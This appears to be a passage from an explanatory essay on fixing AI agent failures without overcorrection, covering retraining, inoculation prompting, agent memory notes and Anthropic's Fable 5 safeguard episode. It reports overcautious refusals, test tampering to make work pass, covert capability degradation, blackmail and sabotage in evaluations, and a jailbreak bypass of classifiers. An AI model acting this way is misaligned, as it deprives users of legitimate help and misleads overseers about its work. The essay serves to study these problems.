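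Atreja and colleagues set a stricter limit of two regressions in total. They test each candidate on a sample of earlier successes and on the test set from the previous round. Both teams also retrain from the original base model every time, so reverting to an earlier version removes all effects of a failed fix. In one test, a first round of retraining raised a classifier's accuracy from 84.9% to 99.3%. A second round lowered it to 98.5%, and the system reverted to the version from the first round.

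A limit of two regressions gives more protection when the test set is larger. Suppose a fix makes the agent ask needlessly about 1% of clear names. The fix has a 92% chance of staying within the limit on 100 test jobs, but only about a 0.3% chance on 1,000.

Retraining without these checks can make a model worse, because reports of failures are often wrong. Atreja and colleagues simulated logs in which a growing share of entries were misleading. On school maths problems, a model retrained on every entry fell from 71.6% to 64.7%, while their system's version rose from 75.9% to 81.2%. Their system can hardly get worse, since it discards any version that does. According to the abstract, plain retraining "degrades by up to 43 points", but 43 points is the final gap between the two methods on trivia questions, where plain retraining lost only about one point.

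### Limiting how far the model moves

Developers can also make side effects less likely during training. A drift penalty adds a cost for departing from the old model:

loss = error on the new examples + β × drift

drift = sum over possible responses of p_new × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the old and new models give to a response, and β sets how much drift counts. Statisticians call this measure of drift the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the old agent, given a clear name, deletes 99% of the time and asks 1% of the time. A new version that asks 2% of the time has a drift of 0.004, while one that asks half the time has a drift of 1.6, about 400 times as much. Developers should apply the penalty to jobs that the old agent handled well, because on ambiguous names it would work against the fix.

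Another option is a low-rank update, or LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 correction to it is the product of two thin tables that together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Restricting the correction in this way tends to reduce forgetting.

Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, combined both methods to correct small missteps in long programming tasks, such as repeating a step that has already failed. They trained the model only on the right actions and used a drift penalty to keep its reasoning close to the original. They noticed that versions that moved further from the original than the released one solved fewer tasks.

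A very small correction can vanish before release, however. Computers store weights with limited precision, so a weight given a tiny correction often rounds back to its old value. Sandha and colleagues found that rounding removed about two thirds of the correction's size in their standard 16-bit model and 93% in a compressed version. A company could therefore test a fix successfully and then ship a model that mostly lacks it. Sandha and colleagues avoid this by rounding the weights at every training step, so that the model learns a correction that works after rounding. Their 16-bit model's score on a test of command-line tasks rose from 60.7% to 69.1%, whereas an ordinary correction trained on the same data lost most of its benefit. Whichever method they use, developers should test the exact version they will release.

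A small change to the weights can still have wide effects, as the one-example repairs in the previous section showed. Research on model editing, which tries to change one fact or behaviour without retraining on a large dataset, offers a better way to check scope. It uses three criteria:

- **Reliability:** the model gives the new response in the case that the developers edited.
- **Generality:** it also does so in rewordings and other cases that the lesson should cover.
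- **Locality:** its responses to everything else stay the same.

A maintenance agent that avoids only the database from the accident passes on reliability and locality but fails on generality, while an agent that refuses all deletions passes on reliability and generality but fails on locality. The locality test should include safe requests that resemble the accident, since almost any edit will leave answers to unrelated questions, such as those about hurricanes, unchanged.

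### Keeping narrow training narrow

Without such restrictions, a model may learn a broad lesson more easily than a narrow one. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* by training models to give bad medical advice, which usually leads them to give harmful answers on other subjects too. Adding a penalty for changes in the model's behavior on other subjects kept the bad advice within medicine. But learning to give harmful answers in general fitted the training data with a smaller change to the weights, which may explain why ordinary training tends to produce that result.

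Another approach is inoculation prompting, in which developers start each training example with an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When every example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

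They then tried this on insecure code and two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the misalignment, though the models still learned the narrow tasks. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention the behaviour had no such effect. A second paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), found that the method also worked in four other settings, without much loss of the intended skills. The instructions that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training worked best.

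Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising, so training on them changes the model's general behavior less. This fits the earlier formula, in which one example's effect on other prompts is proportional to the model's error on that example. If the instruction already makes a Spanish response likely, the error is small and training on the example has little effect on other prompts.

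The unwanted behaviour may still be there, though. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested models with prompts that resembled the models' training data. A version of GPT-4o trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22% when a prompt asked for the answer in a code format. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples reduced misalignment in a model trained only on insecure code, but it still gave misaligned answers about ten times as often with the code format as without it.

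Inoculation had the same weakness. Models that had learned insecure code under the "evil assistant" instruction gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". In another experiment, even an instruction that forbade the behaviour could bring it back. The educational version of the insecure code had seemed safe in the original study, but GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came in a similar educational setting.

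*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In two sizes of Qwen2.5, prompts revived a behaviour most strongly when they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the revival better than similarity in wording or meaning did, although the result is only a correlation. Developers who search for such prompts by reading them may therefore miss some. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the effect by also training with prompts that should not produce the behaviour. Prompts that negate the inoculation were especially useful, since leaving them out increased the average leakage.

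An agent could learn a good lesson just as conditionally, asking about ambiguous names only when a job resembles those in its training data. Bianchi and colleagues' models had roughly this problem, since they learned to refuse harmful questions but not the same requests phrased as instructions.

It is unclear whether inoculation can prevent over-caution. Developers could put "You are far too cautious about deletions" before each training example in which the agent asks first, in the hope that the agent would not be timid in general once the instruction is removed. But the agent might lose the useful caution too.

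### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Examples show an agent what to do but leave it to guess why. Including the reasons in the training data might help the agent work out where a lesson applies.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, mostly favours judgement over fixed rules, partly because training a model on a narrow rule can teach it something broader. Anthropic gives the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject. A model that follows this rule even when it doesn't help the person might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. Anthropic also treats over-caution as a real problem, and asks Claude to take responsibility for its mistakes and learn from them without excessive anxiety or perfectionism. Showing that training achieves these aims would require separate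 evidence.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, which it did 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced this only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses using instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant's actions were equally good in both datasets, but the second contained more reasoning about them. Training on the second dataset reduced the rate to about 3%.

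In another dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice. None of the examples contained such scenarios. The model did as well after training on 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of this advice as it did after training on 85 million tokens of the scenarios, and it did better on a broader test of behaviour. This is good evidence that a model can apply a lesson in situations quite unlike its training examples.

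The result is weaker evidence that the reasons themselves were responsible. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The rewriting may also have improved the responses in other ways. The rates measure only misbehaviour, so they don't show whether the models became needlessly cautious.

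OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method based on whether the model's response is safe, rather than whether the user seems to have bad intentions. Models first learn to reason about the written safety policy. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe responses in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, including partial answers and safer alternatives. Models trained this way were more helpful than those trained to refuse, and their remaining failures were less severe.

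Penalising mistakes in proportion to their severity teaches a model something close to the cost-ratio rule, because maximising such a reward requires weighing the chance and size of a harm against the benefit lost by holding back. The maintenance agent also has options between deleting the database and refusing, such as renaming it and deleting it a week later if nobody complains.

### Training cases for the database agent

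The developers could build a first training set from old job records and copies of databases. The numbers below are only a plausible starting point.

| Kind of case | Right response | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Live databases with ambiguous names, from several customers and naming schemes | Ask | 250 |
| Test copies with ambiguous names | Ask | 150 |
| Test copies with clear names, in requests worded like the one before the accident | Delete | 250 |
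| Ambiguous names where the customer has already confirmed the exact database | Delete | 150 |
| Ordinary jobs from before the accident | As before | 200 |

The second row guards against outcome bias. The agent can't tell these test copies from live databases, so asking is the right decision even though deleting would have done no harm. If the developers labelled each case by whether the database turned out to be live, they would reward the agent for lucky guesses.

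The third and fourth rows supply the harmless halves of contrast pairs, in which two cases look alike but only one is dangerous. Each harmless case should match an "ask" case except for the fact that makes asking unnecessary. Without the third row, the agent might learn to ask whenever it sees the words "clean up", and without the fourth, it might keep asking after it has had an answer. The ordinary jobs help keep the agent from forgetting what it could already do.

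In the "ask" cases, the response should also give the reason, for example that the name fits both a live database and a test copy and that nobody can undo the deletion. Based on the evidence from Claude, giving the reason might help the agent apply the lesson to ambiguous storage folders, though nobody has shown that it would for this kind of mistake.

The developers should keep one naming scheme and one type of storage out of training to test generality, and 1,000 clear names to test locality.

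### What if the next failure is different?

A narrow fix may not prevent the next variant of the failure. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which learned from broader material. Such a fix can even make matters worse, because the test no longer reveals the underlying problem. The researchers still consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness to a particular jailbreak.

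A fix can be narrow about harmless cases and broad about dangerous ones. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the variants helped the classifier recognize jailbreaks it had never seen, while the threshold limited refusals of ordinary queries. Even broad caution doesn't guarantee protection from the next variant, as Bianchi and colleagues' models showed.

The other part is speed, because developers who can close each new gap within a day don't need to predict all of them. But this works only when they notice failures quickly and can tolerate the first one. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate when a single harmful output can cause substantial damage. A company that could not survive losing one database needs a backup or a hard limit on deletions, however quickly it can retrain the agent.

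A quick fix also limits the time lost to temporary over-caution. Suppose the maintenance agent runs 2,000 jobs a year and each question takes five minutes. If it asks about every deletion until the fix is ready, the questions take about 27 minutes in total when the fix takes a day, and more than six hours when it takes two weeks.

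## Lessons from failures kept in an agent's memory

The maintenance agent can also learn from the deletion without retraining, by writing a note that the model reads at the start of every later job. The agent cannot forget the note, but it may draw the wrong lesson from a single accident or misjudge whether the note applies to a new job.

### From Reflexion to playbooks

Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, was an early method of this kind. After each attempt at a task, the agent writes short lessons about what worked, what failed and what to try next, and it reads them before the next attempt. Later systems differ mainly in what they keep and when the agent sees it. As Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sentry*, ExpeL and ReasoningBank select lessons that suit each new task, while ACE keeps a "playbook" of advice in view throughout. Agent Workflow Memory stores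 only procedures from successful attempts.

Such notes often help, but rereading the full record of earlier rounds can help about as much or more. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 text games with strange hidden rules (in one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion). Claude Opus 5 averaged 36.6 points with no memory of earlier rounds, 37.8 with Agent Workflow Memory, 48.8 with Reflexion and 48.2 with the full record. Another model, Kimi K3, averaged 40.4 with Reflexion and 48.0 with the full record. Li and colleagues suggest that a summary can turn a half-understood result into a firm rule, whereas the full record lets the agent reconsider what happened.

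*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) separates notes about failures from notes about successes. GPT-5.5 did 720 tasks under each condition and had to find the right tools among hundreds.

| Notes available | Needed tools found | Average turns | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| About failures | 81.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| About successes | 78.7% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
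| Both | 81.1% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

The failure notes made the agent search more widely, which is the opposite of avoidance. But a wrong call in these tasks only returned an error message, so the result is a poor guide to what an agent would write in its notes after destroying a customer's data.

### The memory trap

*The Memory Trap* tested whether notes from harmless sessions lead to unsafe actions later, using five Claude models and GPT-5.6. Each model first did small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother, and it usually saved a note about this. The researchers then gave it a high-stakes job in a new session with the note loaded. They counted an action as unsafe if the agent went ahead without a check the situation called for. The table covers 200 jobs in which the agent should have asked the user.

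| Model | Unsafe with no memory | With the full record of the chore | With its own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 33% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 17% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

In one case, when Sonnet 4.6 had a note in memory about having deleted some test results, it sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten trials, compared with none of ten without the note. The notes also led agents to skip checks they could have run without bothering anyone.

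Those notes recorded a permission, but another experiment is closer to a lesson from harm. Users described a setback, such as a failed exam, that happened because earlier feedback had let their errors through, and the models recorded in their notes that these users wanted rigour. The models later reviewed 40 sound arguments. Without notes, they claimed to find a flaw at most 4% of the time. With notes, four of the five Claude models did so between 46% and 65% of the time. For example, Opus 4.7 normally praised an argument for serving existing and new customers at once because it rejected a false choice, but with a note it called the same move a straw man.

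Someone who asks for strict feedback does want more criticism, so part of this change is proportionate, but inventing flaws in sound work is an over-reaction. Fable 5, which almost always stayed safe in the first experiment, criticised 54% of the sound arguments, so a model that resists one kind of misleading note may still be misled by another. The researchers designed these situations to expose the problem, so the rates do not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

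### Errors in writing and errors in applying

A writing error occurs when the note covers more situations than the event justified. Suppose the maintenance agent means to record "ask before deleting when the name is ambiguous" but writes only "ask before deleting". An agent that follows this note exactly will ask about every deletion. *The Memory Trap* had a language model rate 599 permission notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. The model rated 93% of the notes broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average.

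An agent makes an application error when it acts on a memory outside the memory's stated scope. Full session records cannot contain writing errors, so the unsafe actions they caused must be application errors. Notes usually caused more harm than full records, which suggests that the writing step adds to the harm.

The largest gap came from an experiment on software tests. Over ten sessions, the models correctly updated outdated tests. They then encountered a correct test that was failing because the program had a fault. With its own notes, Sonnet 5 changed this test 82% of the time so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 1% with the full records and 3% with no memory. Careless note-writing may not explain the whole difference, because models may also give less weight to a long record than to a short rule.

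Agents can still misapply narrowly worded notes. Notes in the three narrowest of the five levels led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its permission notes, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, but its notes still made it less safe. Developers therefore can't tell whether a note is safe just by reading it.

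### Repeating a call that has just failed

An agent may also repeat a mistake within the same job, while it can still read the record of the failure. Most agents keep a transcript of their commands and the results, which the model rereads before each step. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) surveyed the software that connects agents to models and found none that rewrites or annotates failed results, although some agent frameworks add guidance or retry automatically.

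In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, on calling tools in a simulated office. Gumaan compared the probability of a faulty call before and after the transcript showed that it had failed. The faulty call's share of the total probability of four candidate calls rose from 6% to 54%.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral "Call recorded." This splits the effect in two:

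rise in log-probability = effect of having the call in view + effect of marking it as failed

The models were mostly copying. Of the average rise of 17.4 natural-log units, 14.5 came from having the call in view and 2.8 from marking it as failed. If the models had learned from the error message, the effect of marking the failure would have been negative. In a further set of tasks, repairing short programs, that effect was slightly negative but far too small to matter.

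Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. A bare note, "attempt 1 failed", worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call rather than from explaining the failure. Gumaan then let one model with half a billion weights work freely on 24 tasks.

| What happened to a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
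|---|---|---|
| Stayed in view | 31% | 42% |
| Stayed in view, with an instruction not to repeat it | 24% | 58% |
| Replaced with a description | 16% | 33% |
| Stayed in view, but the software blocked the same text | 8% | 42% |
| Deleted with its error message | 80% | 33% |

With so few tasks, the only clear effects were that blocking and deletion changed how often the model repeated itself, and the instruction changed how many tasks it solved. Deletion backfired because this agent always chose the most probable call, so it made the same mistake again when given the same transcript.

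The copying grew weaker in larger models of the same family, and commercial agents use models far larger than any of these. So there is no good reason to expect the maintenance agent to delete another database because it has just read about deleting one. Still, it takes little effort to describe the accident in the note and link to the log instead of pasting in the command.

### Avoidance after one failure

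Few studies have looked at whether a single failure makes an agent avoid a tool or a kind of task. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' logs of a game about combining ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, a system that rewrites its own instructions added a rule against many combinations it had never tried, including one that would have worked. In another run, Opus 5 failed several times, concluded that more valuable gems were impossible and kept repeating the recipes it already had. This looks a lot like the hot stove effect, but two runs are too few to show how common it is. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a test of agents with many connected tools, also reports that models gave up on tasks too early after temporary tool errors.

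*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports how often models refuse tasks after earlier refusals, though not after earlier failures. The researchers put refusals into a conversation and then gave seven models ordinary tasks. One refusal raised the share of tasks refused by at most 2.4 percentage points. Twenty raised it from 0 to 14.8% in Llama 3.1 8B but to only 0.8% in one of the Qwen models. A vivid account of a disaster might have a stronger effect than a routine refusal, but this has yet to be tested.

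Accumulated memories can make an agent either less safe or more cautious. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect notes from harmless tasks only. GPT-4o's rate of carrying out harmful browser requests then rose from 37% to 51%. The rate was 38% when the prompt contained the same amount of other text, so the notes' content caused the increase, not their length. When the memory also included refusals of harmful tasks, the agents stayed safer but completed fewer harmless ones, much as they would with a lower threshold for refusing.

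Ji and colleagues have the best evidence that lessons from failure can do harm when they don't apply. They tested a 9-billion-parameter model on a simulated shopping site, where a perfect score is 1. Removing the failure lessons from ACE's playbook raised the average score from 0.335 to 0.391. In one case, an agent with several such lessons in view found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything. Their own system, Sentry, scored 0.495. It shows the agent a lesson only after detecting a matching failure, and saves a new one only if the agent recovers. When the researchers froze Sentry's lessons and also kept them all in view, the score fell from 0.364 to 0.296.

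A lesson about a severe failure needs a trigger that the agent can notice before it acts, such as an ambiguous name. Recalling a lesson only after a similar failure makes sense for a fruitless search, but it is too late once the agent has deleted a database.

### What a well-scoped note contains

A bad note for the maintenance agent would be "Deleted a customer's live database. This must never happen again. Do not delete databases without approval." It doesn't give the cause, so a later reader can't tell which jobs resemble the accident, and it applies to all 2,000 jobs. A note naming only the lost database would be just as bad because it would be too narrow.

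The format below is a proposal. Researchers have tested some of the ideas behind it, but apparently not the whole.

| Part | Purpose | Text of a better note |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Identifies which feature of the accident mattered | The name fitted both a live database and a test copy, and the agent assumed it was the copy. |
| Conditions | Limit the lesson to jobs with that feature | Applies before a deletion, when the name could refer to a live database. |
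| Action | Gives the agent something to do besides refusing | Look up when anyone last used the database, then ask the customer to confirm which one they mean. |
| Exceptions | Protect harmless jobs that look similar | Go ahead if the name is clear, or if the customer has already confirmed this exact database for this job. |
| Evidence | Lets a reader check and revise the lesson | See the log of job 2,000. One failure in 20 jobs with ambiguous names, none in 1,980 with clear names. |
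| Review date | Prompts somebody to test whether the lesson still holds | Re-test on copies by 1 March, or sooner if the naming scheme changes. Keep the rule until someone has read the results. |

The conditions have the most support. When Ji and colleagues stopped matching lessons to the specific failure, scores fell by 32% on the shopping site and 19% on a set of app-based tasks. Scores fell by 27% and 13% when they saved lessons without verifying that the agent had recovered. This is a reason to ask for evidence, although they checked only whether a remedy had worked, not whether the agent had found the right cause. Li and colleagues suggest linking each rule to the original record. The notes in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* include guidance, evidence, a cue for when to apply it and a level of confidence, but they were compared only as whole notes, so the results can't show which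 of these helps.

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, show why notes need reviewing. Six models did a task with a small online service, which then changed without warning. In one version, a calendar field called "attendees" became "guests". When the documentation was incomplete, agents with up-to-date experience always succeeded, agents with none succeeded 63% of the time, and agents with outdated experience succeeded only 23% of the time. In most of the failed runs, the agent finished by telling the user that the task was done.

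Announcing the change barely helped, so marking a note as old may not help either unless somebody re-tests it. Adding a single check to a history the researchers had written removed most of the harm, because the agents copied the check along with the rest. This is why the action in the better note includes checking when anyone last used the database.

The exceptions are the least certain part of the note, since agents in *The Memory Trap* often ignored the limits of narrow notes. Before relying on the note, the developers should run the locality test described earlier on clear names, with and without it.

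## How AI companies have reacted to recent incidents

The maintenance agent is a hypothetical example, but several AI companies have had to decide in public how much to change after a failure. Their decisions affect millions of users, and outsiders have to judge those decisions mostly by figures the companies choose to publish. The fullest record is of Claude Fable 5. Within about three months in 2026, Anthropic released the model, withdrew it, restored it with tighter safeguards and then loosened those safeguards.

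### A cautious launch

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and gave a small group of approved organisations Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The company thought the model was good enough at exploiting software flaws and at biological research to be of real help to a criminal or a hostile state. It therefore added classifiers to Fable 5 to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other things. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

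Anthropic knowingly blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5, although no accident with the model had prompted this caution. It did so because it did not yet have a classifier that could separate a question about lab results from one about making a pathogen more dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

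Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported that some security experts doubted the safeguards were sufficient. But Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers accused the company of secret sabotage, and within a day it apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. Most critics objected to the dishonesty, but hidden restrictions are also hard to correct. Users who don't know that a classifier has misjudged their request can't complain, so the developer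 loses one of the main sources of evidence that a restriction is too broad.

### The argument for a safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the classifiers block many requests that the company knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin helps the classifiers miss fewer harmful requests and gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks are only slightly effective, so they may unlock only requests in the margin, where the answers are of little use for an attack.

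In an invented example, a model receives a million requests about software, of which 100 are harmful. With a small margin, the classifier stops 95 of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. With a large margin, it stops 99 of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. The classifier distinguishes harmful from harmless requests equally well in both cases (a d′ of about 4), and only its threshold differs. The larger margin stops four more harmful requests and about 40,000 more harmless ones. If each false positive wastes a minute of somebody's time, the larger margin is worthwhile only if a harmful request does damage equivalent to more than 10,000 minutes on average, or about four working weeks.

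Help with a serious cyberattack could easily do that much damage. Passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them also reduces the time lost to the margin. If a refusal wasted ten minutes instead of one, a harmful request would have to do 100,000 minutes of damage to justify the same margin.

When an attacker can get the same answer elsewhere, blocking the request prevents almost no harm, so even a few false positives are too many. Anthropic made this point about the bypass that got Fable 5 suspended.

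### The bypass and the suspension

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone.

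The administration cited national security. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration feared hostile actors could get around the models' safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the order came without details and was based on one narrow bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of advanced models.

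Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the bypass gave attackers very little, although Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

The government had less information at first. An official who cannot yet tell a narrow bypass from one that defeats every safeguard could reasonably suspend a model before testing it, since the possible loss is enormous. But that justifies a suspension only until the tests are done, and Fable 5 didn't return until July 1. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

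Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

If Anthropic's account is right, the bypass reached only the safety margin, so the margin worked and the technical finding hardly justified more false positives. But the finding also showed that the company could lose its main product for weeks over a harmless bypass. With a loss of that size in the cost-ratio rule, a stricter classifier may well have been a proportionate update for Anthropic, even though it was an over-reaction for a programmer whose debugging requests now went to a weaker model.

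A large margin makes such disputes more likely. When a developer blocks more harmless requests, there are more ways to get around a block without obtaining anything dangerous, and each can look like a failure of the safeguards.

The 99% figure also covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't measure how well the fix works against other techniques. *Rapid Response* also tested altered jailbreaks, and the defences did noticeably worse against them.

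### A scale for the severity of a bypass

Anthropic and the government had disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and they had no common way to measure it. After the relaunch, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale with four criteria, which it was working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | What it measures | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
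| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Output that substantially speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on | A technique that works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | One that works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can find the technique | One that is already public |

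Adding the scores gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the scores work like logarithms, as Anthropic suggests, adding them is roughly like multiplying the underlying quantities, so the total resembles pL, the expected loss in the cost-ratio rule. The first two criteria mostly describe how much harm a bypass could do, and the others describe how soon and how easily somebody could carry it out.

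A bypass that scores zero for capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover it then, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but one that lets a model find it today gets level 0 because every scanner already detects it. By the same reasoning, the bypass in Amazon's report would presumably get level 0 if the other models could do everything that Fable 5 did.

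The scale has no counterpart to c, the cost of caution, so it can help a company decide how urgently to respond but not how many harmless requests to accept blocking. It also favours caution, because the people applying it may raise the calculated level but not lower it. This rule makes sense when the formula might rate something disastrous too low, such as several minor bypasses that work together. It would have been less helpful in June, when the question was whether a response had gone too far.

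### Loosening the safeguards

Anthropic began with biology, rewriting the rules that define which requests the classifier should catch. The new rules described harmless uses in detail, and Anthropic asked a range of experts to comment on them. It then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In tests before the August 7 release, biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday medical and educational questions, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model.

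Fable 5.1 followed around the start of September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* first reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, then says that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because the model may now look for software vulnerabilities. These are different measures. If interventions fell from 100 to 40, and 35 of the 60 that disappeared had been triggered by searches for vulnerabilities, the rule change would account for those 35 and a more accurate classifier for at most 25.

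Most of what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report was find vulnerabilities. Less than three months after that report led to a worldwide suspension, Anthropic allowed the same general kind of work in a more capable model, though it still prohibited writing code to exploit the vulnerabilities. This looks more like a correction than like forgetting the incident, because Anthropic had argued since the summer that defenders gain more than attackers from finding flaws that other models can also find.

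The company's announcements give much less information about harmful requests than about harmless ones.

| Change | Effect on harmless or ordinary use | What Anthropic reported about harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, June 9 | Safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions | An outside tester got no answers to single harmful cyber requests |
| New cyber classifier, July 1 | More false positives in routine coding | Reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
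| New biology classifier, August 7 | About 85% fewer biology requests passed to a weaker model | The classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research |
| Fable 5.1, about September 1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session | No evidence of a bypass of critical severity |

The outside tester also tried 30 public jailbreak techniques at launch and still got no harmful answers. But neither announcement of looser safeguards gives the share of harmful requests that the new classifiers miss, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

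The invented classifier stops 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Its developers could cut false positives by 60% by raising the threshold until it stops only 2% of harmless requests, but it would then miss 2.8% of harmful requests instead of 1%. A classifier with better discrimination could make the same cut and still miss only 1%. Either change could be reported as a 60% cut in false positives. Anthropic's description of the biology work suggests real improvement, because the new rules address the cases that the old classifier confused, but a miss rate would be much better evidence.

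Anthropic could at least learn that it was too cautious, because users saw when a request went to another model and complained. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models, whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interruptions. Anthropic had also required business customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, in part to identify false positives. With Fable 5.1, it began moving to a system in which customers store this data themselves and, by default, do any human review. This is better for privacy but may make future mistaken refusals harder to find.

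### Earlier reversals at Google and OpenAI

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people. Users had asked for historical figures, such as German soldiers of the Second World War, and received historically inaccurate pictures of ethnically diverse groups. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

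Google's tuning was itself a reaction to an earlier fault, since image generators tended to show mostly white people when a request didn't specify race. The tuning made sense for a request such as "a doctor", but Google applied it too widely. The pause that followed was also broad, blocking harmless pictures of people along with the embarrassing ones. However, it didn't affect other kinds of image, and it gave Google time to work on the cause. About six months later, Google restored the feature with a new image model, at first only for some paying users and with limits on pictures of children and of identifiable people.

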